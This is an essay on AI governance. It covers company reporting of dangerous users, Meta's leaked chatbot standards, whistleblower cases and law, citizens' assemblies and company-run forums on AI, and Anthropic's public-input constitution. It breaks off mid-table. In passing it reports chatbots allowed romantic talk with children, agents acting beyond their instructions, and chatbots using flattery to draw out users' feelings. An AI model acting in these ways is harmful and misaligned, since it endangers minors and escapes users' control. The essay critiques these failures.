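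OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to America's national clearing house in the first half of 2026, around 300 times the rate of its violence referrals in the third quarter. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise many known images. The law also lets companies disclose a threat of violence in an emergency, but does not require them to. Canada did not require companies to report such threats either when Altman apologised.

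OpenAI has options between a silent ban and a call to the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October it announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end conversations that fixate on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). These measures do less harm when an alarm is false, so OpenAI can apply them on weaker evidence. But ending a conversation does not alert anyone else, and a determined user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

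### When the reviewers approve the error

Managers at Meta erred by approving the company's rules for chatbot answers. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

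Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm with them.

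The standards themselves were wrong, so a reviewer who flagged a flirtatious conversation with a child would have found that the rules allowed it. More layers of approval would not have helped much if lawyers checked only for legal risk, engineers checked only that the rules were workable, and everyone assumed that someone else had considered whether the rules were decent.

Readers outside Meta needed no expertise to see the fault, and the prospect of publicity was enough to make the company fix the text before the article appeared. But the correction depended on Reuters obtaining the document, because the public could not object to rules it had never seen. The correction was also selective, since Meta told Reuters that it had not yet revised some of the other passages the reporters had asked about.

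### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In an earlier case, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, spent a long time raising concerns through internal channels. In December 2023 he began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He found that the product, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, readily produced sexualised pictures of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. It also produced pictures of demons in response to prompts about abortion rights.

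Jones reported the problem and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Microsoft acknowledged the concerns but kept the product available and referred Jones to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not reply, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did. Jones wrote to US senators in January, and on March 6 he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board and made them public.

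Within days, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts that Jones and CNBC had named. Getting that far had taken about three months of internal reports and private letters. The fix was narrow, and CNBC found that the phrase "car accident" still produced gory images. Blocking the published examples is an easy way to answer bad publicity, but it does not change the underlying model.

Microsoft replied that it had robust internal channels for such concerns. It may have had defensible reasons to keep the product on sale, since any image generator will produce some offensive pictures and withdrawing it would have affected every customer. Those reasons do not explain why it refused Jones's smaller requests, such as adding a warning and changing the app's rating so that parents would not think it suitable for children.

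### What protects an employee who goes outside

Jones kept his job, but he had little legal protection against losing it. In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried these employees were legal.

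California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap for companies that develop the most advanced models. It protects staff whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk" even if nothing illegal has happened. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send each person who reports through it a monthly update on what they are doing about the report.

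The law would have done little for the employees who worried about the Tumbler Ridge account, even if it had been in force. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It also doesn't protect reports to the Canadian police. Some of these limits are sensible, because whistleblower laws exist to expose an employer's conduct, whereas an employee who sends a user's private conversations to the police also exposes the user, who may be harmless. A company could instead let a fixed number of trained reviewers make a referral over a manager's objection. People who have read the conversations would then decide whether to risk a false alarm.

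In August 2026, the United States still had no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), published that month, urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. European law is broader in one respect. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can protect an employee who goes to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a tool for anonymous reports. But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a complaint about a company rule that is lawful but unwise.

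In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline for anonymous reports. In its 2025 scaling policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. These channels are useful for telling managers about problems they haven't heard of, but less useful when managers have heard and disagree, because the company still judges the complaint.

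The public record of staff who spoke up is discouraging, though it omits complaints that companies settled quietly. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the reports it covers. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

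OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The company called this a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). They also warned that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to speak. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. David Robinson, a former safety lead who had quit, told NPR that the company's culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

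A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, since details of a model's weaknesses may help attackers and safety staff often handle users' private data. The dismissals could still frighten colleagues who have something important to report. SB 53 does not list outside safety groups among its protected recipients, so the researchers would have been better protected if they had gone to the attorney general, provided that their concerns were serious enough to qualify. A report to the attorney general reaches someone with legal powers, but the public may learn nothing from it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised annual figures on SB 53 reports, which should be the first official indication of how often employees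 use the law.

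## Citizens' assemblies on AI convened by governments and universities

Meta's reviewers approved chatbot rules in which readers outside the company could see faults. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Alice Siu (2025), who helps run Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, took this as a reminder that small groups decide behind closed doors how AI should behave, and argued for including the public in such decisions.

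A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate over several days and make recommendations. The assemblies that governments and universities have held on AI so far have mostly considered what the state should do about the technology rather than how a particular chatbot should treat its users.

### Choosing the members

A simple lottery among volunteers would produce an assembly of the kind of people who volunteer. Organisers therefore set targets, for example for age and education, and choose at random among the groups that meet them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes the general method. Every possible panel that meets the targets gets a probability, and the organisers draw one panel. If *D(P)* is the probability of panel *P*, then volunteer *i* has a chance of selection of

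πᵢ = Σ D(P), summed over all panels P that include i.

Many lotteries can meet the same targets, and some give a person with an unusual combination of traits almost no chance of being selected. A careful organiser will look for a lottery that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible.

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 used a weighted draw of this kind. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. A questionnaire on AI received 734 replies, and 177 of the respondents were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these 177 and replaced anyone who dropped out with another person chosen at random.

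| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were more educated than respondents and less often on the right. The draw more than corrected the difference in education, reducing the share with a university-level education from 49.2% of volunteers to 37.5% of those selected. This required volunteers without that level of education to have about 1.6 times the chance of selection of those with it. The political difference was harder to correct in such a small group, where 8.1% is three people.

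Weighting cannot correct for traits that the organisers left out of their targets. Only about 2.5% of the people invited were willing to attend, and those who did were regular voters with a strong interest in civic life. The EPFL AI Center suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. Such people use chatbots too, and may be the least able to spot a bad answer. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, found from three American cases that people are ready to take part in well-designed deliberation. The Swiss figures suggest that far fewer can spare two weekends for it, at least when the subject is AI.

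### From briefing to vote

Once an assembly has its members, organisers usually plan the seating so that each table mixes backgrounds and opinions, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies on the use of personal data. The Swiss assembly then worked as follows:

- **Day 1.** Members agreed on rules for discussion, such as sharing speaking time and keeping group conversations confidential. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what it takes to develop it. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation and data security with the assembly.
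- **Day 2.** Members questioned Salathé and other experts, and small groups wrote down what they had learned. The groups then listed the issues that mattered most to them. After a preference vote, the assembly had eight clusters of issues.
- **Day 3.** The groups argued about which issues deserved priority, merged some and settled on five. Five working groups each took one issue and set objectives for it.
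- **Day 4.** The groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voting where it had to choose. Members watched the final wording take shape on a large screen.

The Swiss report gives no vote totals, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal passed unanimously or narrowly. Some assemblies forward only recommendations that more than 75% of members support, which in an assembly of 40 means at least 31 votes. Suppose the members are a random sample of the public and vote as the wider public would after the same discussion. A proposal that 80% of the public would support then passes about 73% of the time, and one that 65% would support passes about 6% of the time. A high threshold makes an assembly very unlikely to endorse something most people oppose, but it also blocks many proposals that most people would support.

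### What the Swiss assembly proposed

The 40 members produced 20 proposals, some for policymakers and some for society at large. They wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They asked for an independent body to audit companies and users against standards of good practice, and for authors to have the right to refuse to let AI use their work. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting each other.

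The members' preamble came closest to addressing how AI systems should behave. It summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". The members opposed AI making decisions in their place and urged people not to think of it as human, but they did not turn this into a rule that a developer could follow. The most specific statement about behaviour came from the questionnaire, where 90% of respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. A company could easily write that into a behaviour specification, but deliberation would have been useful for the exceptions, such as a user who asks a chatbot to play a human character and stay in the role.

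Members were very satisfied with the process. The 39 who answered an exit survey gave the final report an average score of 10.4 out of 11 and said, on average, that they had come to see AI more favourably.

No authority had promised to respond to the proposals. The EPFL AI Center presented them as "a working basis" for academic and political debate, and neither its report nor its announcement, *AI, good servant, bad master*, records an official response. Salathé hoped to extend the process to the rest of Switzerland. *From Clicks to Consensus* explains that governments elsewhere may have to give reasons when they reject an assembly's advice. This duty doesn't make the advice binding, but it prevents a government from simply ignoring it.

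### Belgium's panel in 2024

The Belgian foreign ministry convened a panel of 60 citizens, chosen by lot, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel met on three weekends between February and April 2024.

The organisers began with the citizens' thoughts and feelings about AI, because a formal introduction would have set the terms of the debate. On the first day the panel saw demonstrations of 15 applications of AI, in fields from health to defence, and the next day experts answered its questions. On the second weekend, small groups rotated between themes that the citizens had chosen. On the third weekend, other experts criticised the draft before the panel finished it and voted.

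The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published the panel's report in 2024 under the title *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. It sets out nine key messages that the panel approved almost unanimously. The panel said that AI should help workers without replacing them and that humans should stay involved in its decisions. It also said that Europe should invest in its own AI and avoid depending on a few mostly foreign companies. It suggested exploring a minimum age for some applications and payment for artists whose work AI draws on.

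The report also records objections, which help in judging how firm the agreement was. One member thought that making polluters pay for AI's energy use would mostly punish research. Another supported the message on human involvement but abstained because he had been unable to take much part in the debate. Others felt that the panel knew too little about economics to reach a finished view on the subject.

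The citizens answered the same questions before and after the process, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

These are large changes in attitudes to AI, but there was no control group, and the organisers warned against generalising from them. They are also somewhat at odds with what the panel wrote, since it warned of unemployment, lower pay and less money for social security. Perhaps the members had come to think a sensible government could manage these risks.

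The timing limited what the panel could achieve, because negotiators had only recently finished the EU's AI Act, the main law it might have influenced. Journalists were invited to every weekend, but very few came. In their final text, the citizens called their work "a gift to the EU", said they had done their part and asked decision-makers to follow it up. No Belgian or European measure is known to have resulted from the panel.

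### Stanford's poll and Colorado's law

A Deliberative Poll ends by repeating its opening survey instead of having participants draft joint proposals, so its results are percentages. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on the rules in Colorado's AI Act, the first US state law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. They discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. The poll left out chatbots and other generative AI because the law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people.

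The control groups show how much of a change came from deliberating and how much from the news or from answering the same questions twice. The effect of deliberation is

(D₂ − D₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where *D* is average support among the participants, *C* is average support in the control group, and 1 and 2 mark the first and second surveys. If support for a rule rose by 12 points among participants and by 4 in the control group, deliberation would account for 8. The Belgian figures lack the second half of this sum.

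The lab's summary of the project gives the sizes of the groups but not which opinions moved or by how much. At those sizes, if about half of each group supported a rule, the participants' final views would have to differ from the controls' by roughly 9 points nationally, and 18 points in Colorado, to stand out from chance. The Colorado sample could therefore reveal only very large effects. Such effects are possible, since *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how language models influence opinions, notes that earlier Deliberative Polls often found substantial changes in average opinion and gains in knowledge. The polls also sometimes brought opposing sides closer together on complex policy questions.

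That same October, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, separately convened a closed-door group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts to rework the state's AI Act, as Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes. The group reached unanimous agreement in March 2026. In May the legislature passed a bill that repealed much of the original Act and delayed it again, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

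The new law relies on the state's existing discrimination laws instead of imposing a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado narrows its AI law but the FTC says that's not enough* (2026) explains that companies using the systems no longer have to carry out a lengthy impact assessment. Polis's experts may have known of the poll, but there is no sign that it affected their agreement. Unlike the poll's participants, they had a governor waiting to act on their answer.

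### Ireland's call for an assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the best-known example of an assembly that led to a change in the law. It recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Irish politicians have repeatedly called for an assembly on AI but have not set one up.

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI heard evidence in five months of 2025, RTÉ reported. Its first interim report, published that December, made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee repeated the call in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan,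 urged the government, which includes his party, to act.

The government made other plans in October. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported that the Taoiseach, or prime minister, would lead a group of ministers on AI. A day later he announced a forum on AI's effects at work, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Brennan's *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (2026) reported that the parliamentary committee was by then finalising a third report, which some of its members had allegedly tried to weaken. Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on November 3, almost eleven months after the first recommendation, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026).

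Both houses of parliament must pass a resolution to create an Irish assembly, as the Taoiseach explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). The government can also be slow to respond. In May 2024, departments were still drafting replies to two completed assemblies, on Dublin and on biodiversity, according to Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024). Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education* records a member of parliament asking how to stop such reports from being "idly left on a shelf", and the Taoiseach at the time replying that many recommendations had been carried out. Ireland has a better record than most countries, but its assemblies still depend on ministers to act on their recommendations.

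### Has an assembly ever corrected a deployed system?

No assembly convened by a government or university is known to have examined the behaviour of a particular deployed AI system, or to have led a developer to change one. Taiwan's 2024 Deliberative Poll is the nearest candidate, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* gives its subject as how to use AI to improve the integrity of information, which does not cover whether any existing chatbot misbehaves. Forums that AI companies pay for have come closer to examining the companies' own products.

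Assemblies are poorly suited to finding where an AI system doesn't work as its developer intended. An assembly of forty people would not have noticed that some requests to Claude were going to the wrong servers. Even if its members had suspected it, they would have needed Anthropic's engineers to find the cause.

Citizens' assemblies are much better suited to correcting mistaken aims and response rules, where the facts may be clear and the dispute is about what a company ought to do. One example is the threshold for reporting a ChatGPT user to the police. Statisticians can estimate how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause, but they have no special authority on how many needless police visits are acceptable to prevent one shooting. Executives don't either, and they also have a company to protect. A group that includes parents, people who have been mentally ill and people who distrust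 the police could make that judgment with more legitimacy, and perhaps more sensibly.

For that to work, the organisers would have to ask about something much narrower than "AI". They could show members 30 anonymised conversations and ask which ones a company should report, then have the members write down the principle behind their answers. A government or university could run the assembly independently, but it would need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the conversations and can apply the principle.

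### Cost and delay

Assemblies take a lot of people's time. The Swiss one used 160 days of members' time and the Belgian one up to 360. Facilitators, experts, rooms and travel add to the cost, but money alone is a weak objection for a product on the scale of ChatGPT. If an assembly cost $2 million, that would be about a fifth of a cent for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

Members' attention limits an assembly more than money does. The Swiss members needed four days to reach general proposals on five issues, while Meta's standards for chatbot answers ran to more than 200 pages. No assembly could go through such a document line by line. It could review the two or three most disputed rules and leave the rest to staff, but someone would have to choose which rules to send.

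AI may save organisers time. The Belgian organisers recorded some discussions and had a version of GPT-4 summarise them. The summaries largely agreed with the facilitators' notes and only occasionally missed a detail, and today's models are far stronger. However, recordings from a laptop in the middle of a table were sometimes useless. Summaries also don't save the members time, because they still have to listen to each other.

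Delay is a more serious problem. The Swiss report appeared about three months after the last session, while OpenAI released its next flagship model only 50 days after cancelling one. A developer might therefore retire a model before an assembly had finished considering a fault in it. Assemblies are too slow for emergencies, and developers should not wait for one before withdrawing a dangerous update.

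But aims and rules often outlast the models they govern. A company may train several generations of chatbots to be as agreeable as its users like, or apply the same standard for police referrals to all of them. Three months is a tolerable wait for a rule that will last for years, and the company can keep a cautious interim rule in the meantime. Ireland had argued about abortion for decades, so a few more months of deliberation did little harm.

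### Framing by the organisers

Organisers choose the question, the experts and the order of events, and any of these choices can steer the result. At the Swiss assembly, for example, the co-director of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture, which covered open models and Swiss initiatives, and was also one of the experts on the second day. The members later recommended lasting public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build.

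The lecture may not have caused the recommendation, because the members may already have preferred universities to technology companies. In the questionnaire beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That rating is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because people who have heard only one well-presented view of an unfamiliar subject can't easily notice what it left out.

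Belgium's organisers took more care over the problem. They let the citizens choose the themes, brought in speakers from universities, business and government, and had an oversight committee that met four times. But the panel also saw 15 demonstrations of AI at work, which were hardly neutral, and its trust in AI rose sharply. Spending the first day with people whom an AI system had wrongly refused a job or a loan might have lowered that trust instead.

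Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, by a researcher whose team ran a public assembly on AI in the United States, recommends that public research bodies fund both assemblies and academic evaluations of them, to keep them independent of corporate interests. That would address corporate bias, but universities that develop AI and governments that want to attract the AI industry have their own interests, so it is also important that critics help choose the speakers. The best test for bias would be to run two assemblies on the same question with different briefings. If they reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to attribute it to the organisers. A government would also learn of any disagreement before acting on either result, though two assemblies would cost twice as much as one.

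### Lack of expertise

Members of the public know little about how AI works, and their proposals sometimes reflect this. The Swiss assembly proposed a label to guarantee that a person had made a work, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature and perhaps a blockchain. The signature could not guarantee this, because it can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer wrote the text rather than copying it from a chatbot.

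An expert could have pointed this out quickly. The Swiss timetable put expert hearings in the first weekend, before anyone had drafted a proposal, whereas the Belgian panel heard expert criticism of its draft and then revised it. The Belgian order is better for an assembly that recommends technical measures. It gives the experts more influence over the text, so the members should decide the final version, as they did in Belgium.

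The Belgian organisers had a more general answer to the objection. They deliberately left the workings of AI out of the discussions because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". This is convincing for questions of value, since people don't need to understand reinforcement learning to judge whether a chatbot should tell a man he was right to lie to his girlfriend.

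The case for citizens' assemblies is less convincing when values conflict in ways that only a technical person would foresee. An assembly might ask for a chatbot that never flatters anyone and always comforts people in distress, or for a filter that blocks every dangerous request and no harmless ones. Engineers would have to explain the trade-offs, and the members would have to decide again. Most assemblies end before this can happen. The Belgian citizens seem to have understood this when they described their panel as a first step and asked for the work to continue.

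## Public deliberation commissioned by AI companies

A developer that asks the public about its own chatbot can use the answers itself, whereas a government that convenes an assembly on AI has to hope that developers will take an interest in the result. Since 2023 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each put such questions to about a thousand people or more. Only Meta's participants discussed the questions with each other, and only Anthropic trained a model directly on what people had said.

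### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta asked members of the public what principles should guide chatbots' interactions with users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the exercise as a Deliberative Poll, with help from the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report results for 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Meta chose the four countries, which all have many Meta users.

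The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, with arguments for and against, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, software moderated all 166 groups. It managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not volunteered to talk, and intervened when anyone was uncivil. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

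Discussion made some opinions more practical. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a machine with every answer fell from 34% to 19%, while support for a periodic reminder rose from 27% to 37%. In all four countries, 5% or fewer thought afterwards that a chatbot need not identify itself at all. People kept the principle but changed their minds about how often a chatbot should identify itself, which is the kind of detail a behaviour specification needs.

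Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table shows the largest shift in each country after subtracting the change in the control group.

| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Controls' change | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
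| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The Brazilian and Spanish shifts come almost entirely from people who deliberated. In the United States, the control group also turned against the secret use of past conversations, so deliberation explains only about three-fifths of the participants' change. The German result is weaker than it looks because about half of it comes from a fall in the control group, which had started more favourable to national sources than the participants. By the end, the two groups were only about 0.3 points apart.

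The control groups were also an imperfect comparison. About 39% of the people Stanford invited to deliberate took part to the end, compared with 74% of the controls, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds about them. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum began. Chang and colleagues found 30 statistically significant net shifts across the four countries. With 36 proposals tested in each country, chance alone would produce about seven, so most of the 30 are probably real. The four American shifts are less certain, because chance alone would produce about two.

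Meta could have used some of these answers to correct its own rules. After deliberating, between 73% and 78% of participants in each country wanted developers to train chatbots to be friendly companions but avoid romantic relationships. Stanford published these results in April 2024. Sixteen months later, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The forum asked about users in general, but people who opposed chatbot romance for everybody are very unlikely to have approved of it for children. The staff responsible for the standards either never saw the results or did not act on them.

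The forum's answers are less useful where the wording of a proposal included a benefit but no risk. Majorities in all four countries agreed that chatbots could use "conversational tactics" to draw out a user's deepest thoughts and feelings, provided that the user knew, but the proposal's stated aim was to offer "the greatest potential support". Participants had also read arguments against it, but in 2023 there was much less evidence about emotional reliance on chatbots than there is now. A panel that knew about the later experiments on flattery and loneliness might well answer differently.

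Chang and colleagues end with general hopes for the design of chatbots and list no changes that Meta had agreed to make. Meta has continued to hold forums, including one on AI wearables in November 2025, where participants considered what people get in return for sharing their data (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

Also in November 2025, Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part in the forum, which was a Deliberative Poll. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions.

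Participants liked the idea of agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries also wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but by asking them instead of guessing from their location or language.

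A simple survey had already given much the same main answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a poll of more than a thousand people in many countries, which the non-profit ran to inform the forum. About eight in ten wanted agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if that made the agents slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when the AI made an error. The forum's discussions mainly added the conditions under which people would accept more risk.

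These answers matter because market feedback could easily favor agents that ask less often. Someone who says in a survey that an agent should always ask may be irritated by its tenth interruption of the day, and an A/B test would record only the irritation. The forum gives a company a reason to treat an agent that exceeds its instructions as faulty even when customers like the finished work. OpenAI, which cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly over that fault, was not among the six companies.

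The companies' public responses were warm and unspecific. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she described as Cohere's existing priorities. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together. In its March 2026 summary, Meta called public consultation an important step but named no change to a product. A company can easily welcome the advice that agents should ask before doing something risky, but deciding which actions count as risky is harder, and a company could claim to follow the advice while its agents ask only about large payments.

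Alice Siu of the Stanford lab said that a second forum would follow later in 2026, with more companies and a broader agenda.

### How votes became principles for a model

Anthropic's 2023 experiment went much further, because it produced a trained model. Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. Then it writes pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices become a reward signal for reinforcement learning, so anyone who rewrites the principles changes which responses are rewarded in training.

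*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to let the public write the principles for an AI model. Anthropic's staff had drawn up the existing principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two organizations recruited 1,002 US adults who were roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilots without the screening had produced poor data.

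Participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They started with 21 statements from the researchers and, after casting 30 votes, could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

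The researchers turned these into a constitution in five steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
2. They sorted the participants into opinion groups. Software placed people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divided the map into clusters. It found two.
3. They scored each statement by how well it did in both groups.
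4. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the AI judge. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in the third step is called *group-aware consensus*. For a statement *s*, it is

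GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. Multiplying protects the smaller group. Suppose that one group has 800 members and the other 200. A statement that 90% of the large group and 40% of the small one support has 80% support overall, but scores only 0.36. A statement that 65% of each group support scores 0.42 and ranks higher. The lowest score that got into the constitution was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both groups.

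This rule prevents a majority from imposing its views, but it also leaves out the questions on which people disagree most. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, with the median statement scoring 0.25 on an index from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split). This may be partly because many statements were very general. Hardly anyone opposes respect or honesty, but people would probably disagree more about what a chatbot should say when an honest answer will hurt. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts between principles, and acknowledged that choosing the trade-offs would need much more human input.

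The first step also excluded a question that later became important. A participant proposed that "The AI should report illegal activity", and the researchers removed the statement because, as they correctly noted, a new principle in its constitution would not by itself enable a model to make reports. But the participant had raised the question of how a company should respond to what users tell its chatbot. OpenAI faced a version of that question in June 2025, when it decided not to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. A process limited to a model's principles can't correct a company's rules for responding to what users say, even if the public brings them up.

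Unlike an ordinary survey, Polis gave people some exposure to each other's ideas. But they could not answer each other's arguments or question an expert, so the deliberation was much more limited than in Meta's forum.

### The public's model and the standard one

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

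| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
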